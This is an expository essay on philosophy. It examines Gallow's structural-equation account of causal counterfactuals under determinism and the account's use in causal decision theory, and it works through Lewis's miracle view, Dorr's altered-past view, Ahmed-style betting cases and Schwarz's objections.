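# Gallow's causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking, and causal decision theory

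## Why does determinism make trouble for causal decision theory?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one with the best expected outcome, judged by what would happen if you did it. The theory therefore depends on counterfactuals, which are conditionals of the form "if this were so, that would be so". If the laws of nature are deterministic, it is hard to work out which counterfactuals about your own choices are true. Suppose you drank tea this morning, and that the beginning of the universe together with the laws settled that you would. If you had drunk coffee instead, it seems that either a law would have failed somewhere or the universe would have begun differently. Both answers sound wrong, and each leads CDT to recommend a bad bet. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) offers an account of counterfactuals on which neither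 the laws nor the beginning would have been different.

### Two ways to suppose that you jump

In an example Gallow takes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, you are standing on the roof of a tall building with no safety net below. A friend says that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net and you would live. Neither of you seems to have said anything false. But if jumping is possible, "if you jumped, you would die" and "if you jumped, you would not die" cannot both be true.

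The usual explanation is that you and your friend hold different facts fixed. Your friend holds fixed the missing net and works out what the jump would lead to, while you hold fixed your wish to live and work out what must have come before the jump. Your friend's remark is a causal counterfactual, written A □→ C, which means "if A were so, C would be so", holding fixed whatever A does not causally influence. Your reply backtracks, because it implies that if things were different now, they would have been different earlier. The causal reading is the one that matters for deciding what to do. Someone on a roof who took "if I jumped, there would be a net" as a reason to jump would be making a fatal mistake. Counterfactuals below have the causal reading unless stated otherwise.

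### Four claims that cannot all be true

Laws are deterministic when any two possible worlds that obey them are alike throughout if they have the same initial conditions. A world's initial conditions are its state during some brief interval at its beginning. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979) gives a slightly stronger definition, on which two worlds that obey the laws perfectly are exactly alike either at all times or at none. A miracle is an event in some possible world that violates the laws of the actual world. It need not violate the laws of the world where it happens.

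Now suppose that the actual laws are deterministic, that no miracles ever happen, and that you choose option *a* over option *b*. Gallow sets out four claims, each of which is plausible:

- B1, the no-miracle conditional: if you had not chosen *a*, there would have been no miracle.
- B2, the same-past conditional: if you had not chosen *a*, the initial conditions would have been the same.
- B3: there is some true proposition that would have been false if you had not chosen *a*.
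- B4, closure: if P □→ Q and P □→ R, and Q and R together necessitate S, then P □→ S.

B3 asks for very little. The proposition that you chose *a* is already an example.

To derive the contradiction, let T be any true proposition. A possible world without miracles obeys the actual laws. If it also has the actual initial conditions, then by determinism it is exactly like the actual world, so T is true there. "No miracle" and "same initial conditions" therefore jointly necessitate T. By B1 and B2, both would have held if you had not chosen *a*, so by closure T would have held too. Since T can be any truth, every truth would still have been true, which contradicts B3's requirement that some truth would have been false. For example, if T is the proposition that you chose *a*, it follows that if you had not chosen *a*, you would have chosen *a*.

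One of the four must be rejected, and hardly anyone wants to reject B3. Without B3, nothing in a deterministic world depends counterfactually on what you do. Some philosophers who think that determinism rules out free choice might accept this, since on their view there is no point in deliberating in such a world. Gallow answers that we would still want to explain why things happen there, and many good scientific explanations rely on how one thing would have differed had another been different. Gallow's presentation of the puzzle follows Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), which makes a similar point with dominoes. We can work out from a description of a simple deterministic world that a bell would ring if a certain domino fell, and it is not credible that all such reasoning is mistaken.

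Closure looks just as safe. On the standard theories, which go back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, P □→ Q is true when Q is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours where P is true. If Q and R both hold in those worlds, then so does anything that Q and R jointly necessitate. Dorr considers exceptions involving impossible suppositions or infinitely many premises, but points out that the puzzle doesn't depend on either. So anyone who accepts a standard theory has to reject either the no-miracle conditional or the same-past conditional.

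### A small miracle, or a slightly different past

Lewis gives up the no-miracle conditional. His example is a world where Richard Nixon never presses the nuclear button, although the button works perfectly. Lewis considers two candidates for what would have happened if Nixon had pressed it. The first matches actual history exactly until shortly before the press, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, against the laws, and everything afterwards unfolds lawfully into a nuclear war. The second contains no miracle, so by determinism it differs from the actual world at every moment, back to the remotest past. Lewis thinks the first candidate is the right one, because a vast region of perfect match outweighs a tiny, local violation of law.

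This view is attractive mainly because it fits how people reason. When we think about what would follow from a different present, we freely use what we know about the past. If the past varied along with the present, we would know too little to tell which counterfactuals were true. Lewis also doubts that the differences in the rival world could stay small for long. He allows a short transition before the event, because without one, a match lying a foot from the striking surface would have to cover that foot instantly to be struck. So his counterfactuals do backtrack, but only into the very recent past.

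Gallow objects that this view turns an ordinary decision into an inexplicable event. It implies that if you had decided not to read his paper, our best theories of fundamental physics would have been false. But whether you read a paper does not seem to causally influence whether those theories are true.

Dorr keeps the laws and gives up the same-past conditional. On his view, if you had blinked once more than you did, history would have been different all the way back, but only in negligible microscopic respects until shortly before the blink. This largely answers Lewis's worry. In the deterministic theories that physicists take seriously, the state of the world evolves continuously, so a world that starts close enough to the actual one will stay as close as you like for any finite stretch of time. What you know about yesterday's breakfast would therefore still have been true, and you can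 go on using it. The tendency of small differences to grow, which Lewis counted against the view, helps it, because worlds that are almost indistinguishable until now can differ widely a second from now, including in which neurons fire. Dorr bases this last claim on a conjecture from statistical mechanics, which he defends as plausible but does not prove.

Dorr's positive case for keeping the laws involves Frank, a philosopher of physics who has devoted his career to defending a simple deterministic law, L. L is true, but Frank is debating Nancy, who thinks it has exceptions. Nobody has put a glass of water on his lectern. On Lewis's view, if somebody had given Frank a glass of water, L would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake. Dorr finds this bizarre, and it is hard to disagree.

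It is hard to construct an equally bizarre case about the past for someone who holds the laws fixed. The case would need a person who had staked a career on a claim about the early universe that, given the laws, rules out a glass of water on a particular lectern. Stated in the language of physics, that claim would have to specify a huge number of quantities to a huge number of decimal places, and no human could formulate it. The closest Dorr can get is Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, entail that there is no glass on her lectern during this debate. If someone had put a glass there, Lavinia would have been wrong. That sounds much less strange, because she staked her career on whether a glass would be put there.

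The contrast between Frank and Lavinia does favour keeping the laws, if one of the two has to vary. It does not touch Gallow's objection to a different past, which is that we have no causal influence over the initial conditions, whether the difference is microscopic or not. If causal counterfactuals hold fixed whatever the choice does not influence, the initial conditions should stay exactly as they were. (Dorr's claims concern what he calls "standard" counterfactuals, and Gallow leaves open whether these are the same as causal ones.)

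A softer position is to accept neither that there would have been a miracle nor that there would have been none. Philosophers who allow for this position usually say that there might have been a miracle, or that the initial conditions might have been different. Gallow thinks this is no better. If your choice has no influence on the laws or on the beginning of the universe, these "might" claims seem false for the same reason as the "would" claims.

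### From counterfactuals to choices

So far the problem may look like one about the meaning of English sentences. It becomes a problem about rational choice because of how CDT calculates. In the version that Stalnaker proposed and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, the utility of an option *x* is

U(x) = Σₒ Pr(x □→ o) · D(o)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, Pr is your subjective probability, and D(*o*) is how desirable the outcome is to you. For each outcome, you multiply its desirability by the probability that it would result if you chose *x*, then add up the results. You should choose the option with the highest total. Other causal decision theorists have written the formula differently, but Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the theory's founders all accepted a counterfactual formulation, though they disagreed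 about how to interpret the counterfactuals and how much they settle. McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that the other versions run into similar difficulties with determinism.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. If *q* is your probability that the million is there, and desirability is measured in dollars, the utility of taking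 one box is 1,000,000*q* and the utility of taking both is 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. CDT therefore favours taking both boxes by $1,000, whatever *q* is.

This calculation holds yesterday's prediction fixed, which both Lewis and Dorr can allow. Lewis's miracle comes after the prediction, and the microscopic changes Dorr allows in the past need not alter what the predictor did. A decision problem makes trouble only if the money at stake depends on what each view allows to vary.

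### Two bets

Gallow adapts two such problems from Arif Ahmed, a critic of CDT. In *Betting on a miracle*, you have no doubt that determinism is true and that no miracle ever happens, past or future. You must take one of two bets:

| | There is no miracle | There is a miracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

It seems obvious that you should take *a*. You are certain that *a* pays $10 and that *b* pays $1.

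Now suppose that Lewis is right and that choosing differently would have taken a miracle. If you in fact take *a*, there is no miracle and you get $10. But if you had taken *b*, there would have been a miracle, and *b* would have paid $11. If you in fact take *b*, there is again no miracle and you get $1. But if you had taken *a*, there would have been a miracle, and *a* would have paid nothing. Taking dollars as the measure of desirability, the utilities are:

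| | Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If you in fact take *a* | 10 | 11 |
| If you in fact take *b* | 0 | 1 |

Bet *b* is better than *a* in both rows. The overall utility of each bet is the average of its two entries, weighted by how likely you think you are to take *a* or *b*. If your probability of taking *a* is *p*, the utility of *a* is 10*p* and the utility of *b* is 11*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 10*p* + 1. According to CDT, *b* is therefore better by one dollar for every value of *p*, even if you don't yet know which bet you will take.

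A defender of CDT can't accept this on the same grounds that two-boxers accept usually walking away with less money than one-boxers. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays more whether or not the million is there. Here *b* pays less than *a* in the only situation you take to be possible, and it ranks higher only because the calculation treats your switching bets as something that would break a law of nature.

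*Betting on the past* has the same payoffs. You are again sure of determinism, and equally sure that the universe's initial conditions were *c*. Bet *a* pays $10 if the initial conditions were *c* and nothing otherwise. Bet *b* pays $1 if they were *c* and $11 otherwise. Again *a* looks like the rational choice, although you are now in roughly Lavinia's position, with money at stake instead of a career.

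On Dorr's view, if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been slightly different, and so not *c*. So if you in fact take *a*, you get $10, but *b* would have paid $11. If you in fact take *b*, you get $1, but *a* would have paid nothing. These are the same four payoffs as before, so CDT again prefers *b* by a dollar.

Each view handles the bet that the other gets wrong. With Lewis's counterfactuals, the initial conditions would have been *c* whichever bet you took, so in *Betting on the past* CDT compares $10 with $1 and chooses *a*. With Dorr's, there would have been no miracle either way, so CDT chooses *a* in *Betting on a miracle*. Giving up B3 would be worse than either view. As Gallow points out, every option would then always have the same utility, and no choice could ever be irrational.

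Some philosophers respond by modifying CDT or by denying that these are genuine decisions. Gallow prefers to reject the counterfactuals that cause the trouble. If the no-miracle conditional and the same-past conditional are both true, then *a* would pay $10 and *b* would pay $1 in both problems, so CDT recommends *a* in both. Keeping both conditionals and B3 requires rejecting closure, as Gallow does.

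## How does Gallow's semantics work out what would have happened?

The standard theories imply Closure, so rejecting it requires a different account of what makes a counterfactual true. Gallow's account first describes what causally influences what, then uses that description to determine which counterfactuals are true. The standard theories determine this directly from similarity between possible worlds, whereas Gallow's account uses similarity only in the first step.

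### Setting a value and solving for the rest

On this account, causal influence holds between variables. A variable is a feature that can take different values, such as whether you throw a ball, how much you eat at dinner, or when a game ends. It matters which possibilities a variable groups together, but the numbers we assign to its values are arbitrary.

A structural equation states how the values of some variables causally determine the value of another. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin flip. Let B be 1 if you bet on heads and 0 if you don't. Let H stand for the coin, with 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let W be your winnings in dollars. Then:

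W := B · H

If you bet, you win a dollar on heads and lose a dollar on tails. If you don't bet, you get nothing. The sign := means that your bet and the coin determine your winnings, not the other way around. When this is the only equation in the system, it also implies that the three variables don't influence each other in any other way, so your bet doesn't affect the coin. If the coin were rigged to depend on your bet, the system would need a second equation, with H on the left and B on the right.

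A causal model consists of variables, their equations, and starting values for the variables that have no equation. To find out whether C would have had the value *c* if A had had the value *a*, you delete A's equation if it has one, set A to *a*, keep everything else the same and solve. If C = *c* in the solution, the original model validates the counterfactual. If A already has the value *a*, you leave the model unchanged, so that the consequent is true whenever the antecedent and the counterfactual are both true.

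A firing squad example from Gallow's *A Theory of Structural Determination* (2016) shows what deleting an equation does, which the coin example can't show because B has no equation. Two riflemen fire if and only if their captain gives the order, and a deserter dies if at least one of them fires. With C for the order, L and R for the left and right riflemen firing, and D for the death, the equations are L := C, R := C and D := max(L, R). In fact, the captain gives no order. To work out what would have happened if the left rifleman had fired, we replace L := C with L = 1. C stays at 0, so R is still 0, but D is now 1. The deserter would have died, although the captain would still have given no order and the right rifleman would still not have fired. Someone who kept L := C and reasoned backwards from the shot would conclude that the captain had given the order and that both men had fired.

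This procedure is standard in the study of causal models. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give the usual reason, which is that changing a variable from outside should alter only what lies downstream of it. In Gallow's models of the two bets, your choice has no equation, because whatever caused it lies outside the model. The test therefore changes one starting value and deletes nothing. Deleting an equation would be awkward for a theory meant to avoid miracles, since it looks very much like breaking a law, and von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, describe such interventions as small miracles.

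### When a model is correct

It is easy to write down a model that validates a silly counterfactual. Gallow's example has one variable for whether he cut his toenails on 8 November 2016 and another for whether Donald Trump won the election, with an equation on which the first determines the second. In that model, Trump would have lost if Gallow had left his toenails alone. So the truth conditions mention only correct models:

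- A counterfactual is true if some correct model validates it.
- It is false if some correct model validates its negation.
- If no correct model does either, the theory gives no verdict.

Gallow defines correctness using the selection function from the standard theories. For a proposition A and a world *w*, s(A, *w*) is the set of worlds where A is true that are not too different from *w*. Gallow uses this function only to test equations. He rejects the standard rule for causal counterfactuals, on which A □→ C is true at *w* if C is true throughout s(A, *w*). By "not too different" he means similar by ordinary standards at the time of the antecedent. Later differences don't count, however large, because small changes can grow into large ones.

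A model with a single equation is correct if it meets three conditions. (The variables on the right-hand side of the equation are the parents of the variable on the left.)

- **E1.** All the variables in the equation are distinct.
- **E2.** However you vary the values of some or all of the parents, the equation holds in every not-too-different world where they have those values.
- **E3.** No parent influences another, alone or together with further variables. One parent would influence another if, in all the not-too-different worlds where you vary the first, the second followed it according to some fixed rule. A rule that always returns the same value doesn't count.

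E1 excludes connections that are not causal. If you hadn't played cards, you wouldn't have played poker, but playing cards didn't cause you to play poker. E1 also prevents some false counterfactuals. Suppose you win money if and only if a die lands on 5, and it does. We could try to model this with one variable for whether the die lands high (4, 5 or 6), another for whether it lands odd, and an equation on which you win if it does both. The equation meets E2. But if we treat the two variables as separate starting values, then "if the die hadn't landed high, it would still have landed odd" comes out true, which seems wrong because a die that doesn't land high might land on 2. Letting one variable influence the other doesn't help. Depending on the direction of influence, either this counterfactual or "if it hadn't landed odd, it would still have landed high" comes out true. E1 excludes the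 model because landing high and landing odd overlap.

Gallow doesn't fully define distinctness. He requires at least that every combination of the variables' values be possible, but this isn't enough. The die can land high and odd, high and even, low and odd, or low and even, yet the high/low and odd/even variables still overlap.

For models with several equations, Gallow's 2016 paper assigns each determined variable a causal field, a set of worlds throughout which its equation must hold. The field must include the worlds reached by varying the other variables, and those reached by making further suppositions from there. A model also fails if it omits influences, meaning that another model with the same variables passes this test and contains all the same influences and more. In the simple case, E3 rules out such omissions. Suppose Suzy and Billy are near a window, and Billy will throw a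 rock at it only if Suzy doesn't. A model in which both throws influence the window but neither influences the other is incorrect, because it omits Suzy's influence on Billy.

Causal fields also make it clearer when we may delete an equation. Supposing that the left rifleman fires must take us outside the field of his equation but keep us inside the fields of all the others. Bribing the captain to order the rifleman to fire would not take us outside the field of the rifleman's equation, because he would still be obeying the captain.

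### If you had bet on the coin

Suppose you refuse the coin bet and the coin lands heads, so that B = 0 and H = 1. If we set B to 1 and keep H at 1, the equation gives W = 1, so you would have won if you had bet. We still have to check that the model is correct.

E1 requires W to cover a dollar won in any way, not just from this bet. Otherwise, W = 1 would entail B = 1 and the two variables would overlap.

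E2 amounts to eight requirements. You can set B to 0 or 1, or leave it open, and you can set H to 1 or −1, or leave it open. That gives nine combinations, but the one that leaves both open supposes nothing, so eight remain.

| Supposition | What must hold in all the selected worlds |
| --- | --- |
| B = 0 | W = 0 |
| B = 1 | W = H |
| H = −1 | W = −B |
| H = 1 | W = B |
| B = 0 and H = −1 | W = 0 |
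| B = 0 and H = 1 | W = 0 |
| B = 1 and H = −1 | W = −1 |
| B = 1 and H = 1 | W = 1 |

All eight hold as long as the terms of the bet stay the same in the selected worlds. The second row, which matters most, requires only that your winnings match the coin, whichever way it lands, not that you win in every selected world where you bet.

For E3, Gallow supposes that the selected worlds where you bet include some where the coin lands heads and some where it lands tails. No rule then links how the coin lands to whether you bet, so your bet does not influence it. Making the coin land differently doesn't require changing your earlier decision, so you refuse the bet in all the selected worlds where it does. Gallow admits that this does not fully prove that your bet has no influence, since it might influence the coin in combination with something else. But the obvious candidates, such as the coin's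 initial speed and spin, determine how it lands whether or not you bet.

On the standard semantics, the same selection function makes the counterfactual false, because you don't win in all the selected worlds where you bet. In some of them, the coin lands tails and you lose. Gallow gets a different answer because he uses the selected worlds only to check the equation, and takes the fact that the coin landed heads from the actual world. The difference is clearest in the 2016 version of the case, where the laws leave it to chance how the coin lands.

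The problem goes back to Sidney Morgenbesser. Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin* reports a consensus that the counterfactual is true and a widespread belief that any plausible semantics has to invoke causal independence to make it true. The usual repair is to select only worlds that preserve whatever the bet doesn't causally affect, including how the coin landed. But if we then define causal influence using the selection function, the account is circular. Gallow doesn't think the circle would be vicious, but he counts avoiding it as an advantage. His theory can explain why your bet has no influence on the coin instead of assuming it. He also needs the counterfactual to be true because, if I talk you out of the bet, I seem to have prevented you from winning a dollar.

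Loewenstein herself argues that there is good reason to doubt the counterfactual. If she is right, the coin example is evidence against Gallow's theory. Wolfgang Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, accepts the usual verdict but changes the example. He supposes that if you bet, someone flips the coin gently with the left hand, and if you don't, they flip it vigorously with the right. You don't bet, and the vigorous flip lands heads. Schwarz doesn't think you would have won if you had bet, because it would have been a different flip and nobody knows how it would have landed. But W := B · H still seems to meet all three conditions, so Gallow's theory implies that you would have won.

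Gallow replied in the comments that your bet does influence the coin in this case. The bet affects which hand flips the coin, which affects its speed and spin, and these affect how it lands. So the model violates E3, although the influence is not deterministic and requires a more general theory. Schwarz answered that E3 as written rules out only cases where the coin follows a fixed rule based on the bet, and here it follows none. Even if we strengthened E3 to cover changes in probability, he added, we could suppose that both hands give exactly the same probabilities for speed and spin. "You would have won" still seemed false to him.

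Schwarz reads E3 correctly, and his point bears on the advantage Gallow claims. The model passes E3 in both the original case and the two-handed case because the coin lands both ways in the selected worlds where you bet. The test therefore can't distinguish a bet that doesn't affect the flip from one that replaces it with another flip, a distinction other theories draw using causal independence.

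### Why the actual world has company

Gallow also requires the selection function to obey only weak centring, which means that if A is already true, the actual world is selected but others may be too. Many standard theories impose strong centring, on which the actual world is the only world selected in that case.

He argues for this with an unlikely causal claim, that whether Jesus was born determines whether the Defenestration of Prague happened. (An earlier draft specifies the one in 1618, when Bohemian Protestants threw Catholic officials out of a window.) For this equation to be correct, the Defenestration must not happen in the not-too-different worlds where Jesus is not born, and it must happen in the not-too-different worlds where he is. The first requirement seems to be met, since without Jesus there would have been no Catholic Church and no Reformation for Bohemians to quarrel over.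 Strong centring makes the second trivial, because Jesus was in fact born, so the only selected world is the actual one, where the Defenestration did happen. The equation would then be correct, and Jesus's birth would have determined an event sixteen centuries later.

Gallow avoids this by also selecting worlds where Jesus is born slightly differently, such as with a birthmark or a cleft palate. These changes could have altered his childhood and how people received his teaching. Over the centuries they would have changed which sperm fertilised which egg, so in many of these worlds none of the people who actually lived in the sixteenth century ever exist. The Defenestration depends sensitively on the birth, but the birth does not by itself guarantee it, and we can only tell these two relations apart by considering more than one way for the birth to happen.

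Weak centring ensures that a correct equation at least fits the actual facts. On the standard semantics, giving up strong centring would mean we could no longer infer A □→ C whenever A and C are both true. Gallow keeps that inference without strong centring, because his test doesn't change the model when the antecedent is already true. He presents the choice of weak over strong centring as a stipulation about a technical device, not as a claim about English.

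Schwarz objects that the similarity in Gallow's semantics can't be similarity in the ordinary sense, because the actual world is more similar to itself than to any world where a law fails. Yet on Lewis's way of selecting worlds, Gallow's defence of the no-miracle conditional requires selecting such worlds even when the supposition is something you actually did. This part of the objection seems weaker than Schwarz suggests, because Gallow selects worlds that are *not too different*, and several worlds can meet that threshold even if one of them matches perfectly.

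Schwarz's follow-up is harder to answer. The Jesus example works because a birth can happen in many ways, but we could describe an act so precisely that it can happen in only one way. We don't want to say that the laws would have held if you had taken a bet, but would have failed if you had taken it in one exact manner. Gallow replies that acting in precisely the way you did is not one of your options, so decision theory is unaffected. He also suggests that the selected worlds can differ slightly in other respects, even if the act is exactly the same. Schwarz accepts that they could, but asks for an independent reason why they should. The Jesus example doesn't provide one, because it only supports varying how an event happens, not the rest of the world.

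### Cars that vanish from the valley road

Schwarz takes another example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. A dam bursts and sweeps away several cars on the road through the valley, killing some of the people in them. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died, and there would have been no inquiry into why the cars had disappeared. We naturally suppose that the cars never entered the valley, which means letting the moments before the flood differ a little. This lead-in is called a ramp, and Lewis allows the same kind of short transition before a match is struck.

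Let E be 1 if cars enter the road shortly before the flood, R be 1 if cars are on the road when the flood comes, and I be 1 if there is an inquiry. There will be an inquiry if cars enter and then aren't there, so I := E · (1 − R). In fact, E and R are both 1. Setting R to 0 and leaving E at 1 gives I = 1. This implies that if there had been no cars on the road, there would have been an inquiry into how the cars disappeared, which is absurd.

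Schwarz thinks the equation is plausibly correct whether or not the selected worlds include a ramp. This seems to overlook that whether cars enter the road determines whether any are on it when the flood comes. One parent therefore influences the other, and a model with this equation alone violates E3. But Schwarz has a separate objection that avoids this problem by using equations with only one parent, and it shows that Gallow's conditions give a wrong result with or without a ramp. With a ramp, cars enter in exactly those selected worlds where cars are on the road during the flood. The equation E := R is then correct, so whether cars are on the road during the flood influences whether they entered it earlier, which reverses the direction of causation. Without a ramp, cars that had entered the road vanish in the selected worlds where R is 0, and an inquiry follows. The equation I := 1 −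 R is then correct, and setting R to 0 again leads to the absurd inquiry.

Gallow answers that variables carry presuppositions and have values only when those presuppositions are met. He gives the example of a switch connected to a lever that opens and closes a duct. If you suppose that the switch moves, you might imagine that the lever moves with it, or that the connection breaks and the lever stays where it is. Gallow distinguishes a variable that has a value whether or not the switch is connected from one that has a value only when it is connected. Only the second influences the duct. Similarly, he says, the variable we normally have in mind for whether cars enter the road presupposes that cars are on the road during the flood.

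Schwarz replied that he didn't understand why E would presuppose that there are cars on the road, since if no cars enter, there are surely none on it afterwards. He added that the problem was that E ought to change along with R. Both points seem right. With Gallow's presupposition, E would have no value in the worlds the example is about, where the road is empty. Gallow also says that his paper is compatible with a limit on which variables can influence one another, and such a limit might exclude E := R. But he doesn't state one in the paper, and whether cars enter a road is a very ordinary variable.

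## How can the laws and the past both stay as they are?

Gallow gives each of the two bets its own causal model, one with a variable for miracles and the other with a variable for the initial conditions. The first model validates the no-miracle conditional and the second validates the same-past conditional. On his theory, no correct model can contain both variables along with your choice, which is why closure fails.

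### The two bets as causal models

Let A be 1 if you take bet *a* and 0 if you take bet *b*, and let W be your winnings in dollars. In *Betting on a miracle*, let M be 1 if there is a miracle and 0 if there isn't. Gallow's equation for your winnings is:

W := 10·A·(1 − M) + 11·(1 − A)·M + (1 − A)·(1 − M)

Each term covers one cell of the payoff table, and the cell that pays nothing needs no term. In *Betting on the past*, C is 1 if the initial conditions were *c* and 0 otherwise:

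W := 10·A·C + 11·(1 − A)·(1 − C) + (1 − A)·C

Suppose you in fact take *a* in the first problem, so A = 1 and M = 0. To find out what *b* would have paid, we set A to 0 and leave M at 0, which gives W = 1. If you in fact take *b*, setting A to 1 gives W = 10. The second problem works the same way, with C staying at 1. In both problems the utilities are therefore:

| | Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* |
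| --- | --- | --- |
| If you in fact take *a* | 10 | 1 |
| If you in fact take *b* | 10 | 1 |

CDT now values *a* at $10 and *b* at $1, however likely you think you are to take either.

This helps only if the models are correct. The variables in each model are distinct (E1), as long as W again covers money won in any way. The equations also have to hold throughout the selected worlds (E2), whether we select worlds as Lewis does or as Dorr does. In the selected worlds where you take *b*, it pays $11 if those worlds contain miracles and $1 if they don't. The first equation gives the right amount either way. For the past bet, Gallow also assumes that the selected changes to the initial conditions are microscopic. Larger changes could lead to a world where nobody offers you the bet, and A would have no value there.

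The last condition, E3, says that neither variable on the right-hand side may influence the other. Here it only matters whether A influences M, because even if M influenced A, we would delete A's equation before setting A to 0, and M would stay at 0. So Gallow only has to show that your choice doesn't influence M or C.

### Why your choice influences neither

If your choice influenced M, alone or with other variables, some rule would give the value of M from the values of those variables in all the selected worlds, and the rule would not always return the same value. Gallow shows that no such rule exists for M or for C, on either way of selecting worlds.

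- **Miracles, selecting worlds as Dorr does.** A selected world contains a miracle only if the supposition requires one. But if some values of the variables required a miracle, the variables would not be distinct from M. So M is always 0, and the rule is constant.
- **The past, selecting worlds as Lewis does.** Variables distinct from C concern times after the beginning. Suppositions about later times leave the initial conditions alone, so C is always 1, and the rule is again constant.
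- **Miracles, selecting worlds as Lewis does.** Take the values that the variables actually have. By weak centring, the actual world is among the selected worlds, and it contains no miracle, so the rule must return 0. But the function also selects other worlds with the same values, and these contain miracles. So the rule must return 1 for the same values, which is a contradiction.
- **The past, selecting worlds as Dorr does.** The actual world gives C = 1 for the actual values. The other selected worlds with those values have slightly different initial conditions and give C = 0, so there is again a contradiction.

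The last two proofs matter most, because they cover the combinations that led CDT to choose *b*. Both depend on rejecting strong centring. Schwarz shows that if we kept it, the only selected world where you take *a* would contain no miracle, and every selected world where you take *b* would contain one. The equation M := 1 − A would then hold, and your choice would influence whether the laws hold.

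The independence that Gallow proves is therefore rather weak. On Lewis's way of selecting worlds, every selected world where you take *b* still contains a miracle. The only reason your choice doesn't count as an influence is that some of the selected worlds where you take *a* in a slightly different way than you actually do contain one too. This reasoning has some merit, since it suggests that the miracles come from any departure from actual history, not from taking *b* in particular.

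### Why closure fails

Influence on one fact need not extend to whatever that fact necessitates, but this doesn't explain the failure of closure. In Gallow's example, a doctor's decision to give morphine influences whether a patient dies painlessly. Dying painlessly necessitates dying, but the morphine doesn't influence whether the patient dies. Even so, "had the doctor given morphine, the patient would have died" is true. A counterfactual doesn't require any influence between its two parts, and we hold the death fixed because the morphine doesn't affect whether the patient dies.

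The failure comes from E1. Given determinism, M = 0 and C = 1 together necessitate A = 1, so A cannot be set to 0 while M and C keep those values. The three variables are not distinct, and no correct model contains all of them.

This is a counterexample to closure. The no-miracle and same-past conditionals are both true, so closure would imply that if you hadn't taken *a*, you would have taken *a*. That conditional is false, because setting A to 0 in either model leaves it at 0.

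It also leaves two counterfactuals without a verdict:

- If you hadn't chosen *a*, either the initial conditions would have been different or there would have been a miracle.
- If you hadn't chosen *a*, the initial conditions would have been the same and there would have been no miracle.

Both would need a model that relates your choice to M and C at once. Gallow accepts that the first has a true reading in English, but he isn't sure that this reading is causal.

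Schwarz objects that CDT may need counterfactuals about overlapping variables. Suppose you enjoy playing cards and are deciding between poker and a walk. It seems relevant that if you played poker, you would be playing cards. Gallow replies that one variable can record both whether you play cards and which game you play, and your preferences can depend on that variable. This works for poker but doesn't help with the laws and the past, because a single variable recording both whether there is a miracle and whether the initial conditions were *c* would still have a value that forces you to take *a*.

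### Is "whether there is a miracle" a proper variable?

Causal models usually describe local matters, such as how fast someone threw a ball. Schwarz doubts that a variable M for whether anything ever violates the laws belongs in such a model. He also doubts that M is distinct from your choice. In Gallow's paper, a variable sorts possible regions of spacetime, so M = 0 seems to correspond to the entire history of a law-abiding world, which includes your choice.

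Gallow answers with a technical definition of overlap adapted from Lewis's work on events. Roughly, your choice and M don't overlap because you could take either bet with or without a miracle. He adds that this works only if we exclude artificial variables. Schwarz had adapted an example of one from Jaegwon Kim. When Socrates dies, his wife Xanthippe becomes a widow. We could define an event that occurs wherever Xanthippe is at the moment Socrates dies. This event is distinct from his death but always accompanies it, so Gallow's conditions would allow an equation in either direction, although neither event causes the other. Schwarz worries that any rule strict enough to exclude this event would also exclude M.

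Gallow proposes that a variable's value should depend only on what happens inside the region where it has that value. This restriction excludes the widowing but not M, because whether something in a region breaks a law doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. He also says he took M to describe only a region just before your decision. Schwarz replies that the paper contains no such restriction on variables, and that the bet was supposed to be about any violation, not one particular miracle.

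A more serious problem with reading M locally is that if M covers only the moments before your decision, M = 0 and C = 1 no longer necessitate A = 1. A miracle a century earlier could lead from the initial conditions *c* to your taking *b*. Every combination of values would then be possible, and Gallow's explanation of why no correct model contains all three variables would fail. His account of closure requires M to cover all of history, but his defence of M as an ordinary causal variable relies on M being local.

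### Laws with an adjustable parameter

A slightly vaguer variable may get around E1 if E1 excludes a model only when some combination of its variables' values is impossible. Schwarz supposes that the true laws have the form L(x), where x can only be 0 or 1 and is in fact 1. Let L be 1 if unviolated laws of this form hold, whether x is 0 or 1. Let C be 1 if the initial conditions are the actual ones, B be 1 if you bet that the Holocaust never happened, and W be 1 if you win. If x = 1, the actual initial conditions lead to the Holocaust and to your refusing the bet. If x = 0, they lead to a history without the Holocaust in which you take the bet.

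Every combination of values is possible, because L leaves x open. The equation W := C · L · B also seems to meet the other conditions. Since C and L are in fact 1, setting B to 1 gives W = 1. This implies that if you had bet that the Holocaust never happened, you would have won, so the Holocaust would never have happened.

Gallow first replied that the equation is incorrect, because a small miracle that made you take the bet would not undo the Holocaust. He withdrew this answer a few hours later, because such a miracle would make L equal to 0, and the equation would then correctly imply that you don't win. He appealed instead to the stronger condition behind the causal fields in his 2016 paper. That condition also covers worlds reached by further suppositions.

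Suppose we start with a selected world where C, L and B are all 1. In that world x is 0, there was no Holocaust, and you win the bet. We then select the worlds where you take the bet that are not too different from *that* one. On Lewis's way of selecting worlds, some of them contain a small miracle, so L is 0. But there was still no Holocaust, and you still win, although the equation gives W = 0. On Dorr's way, C is 0 instead, and the equation fails for the same reason.

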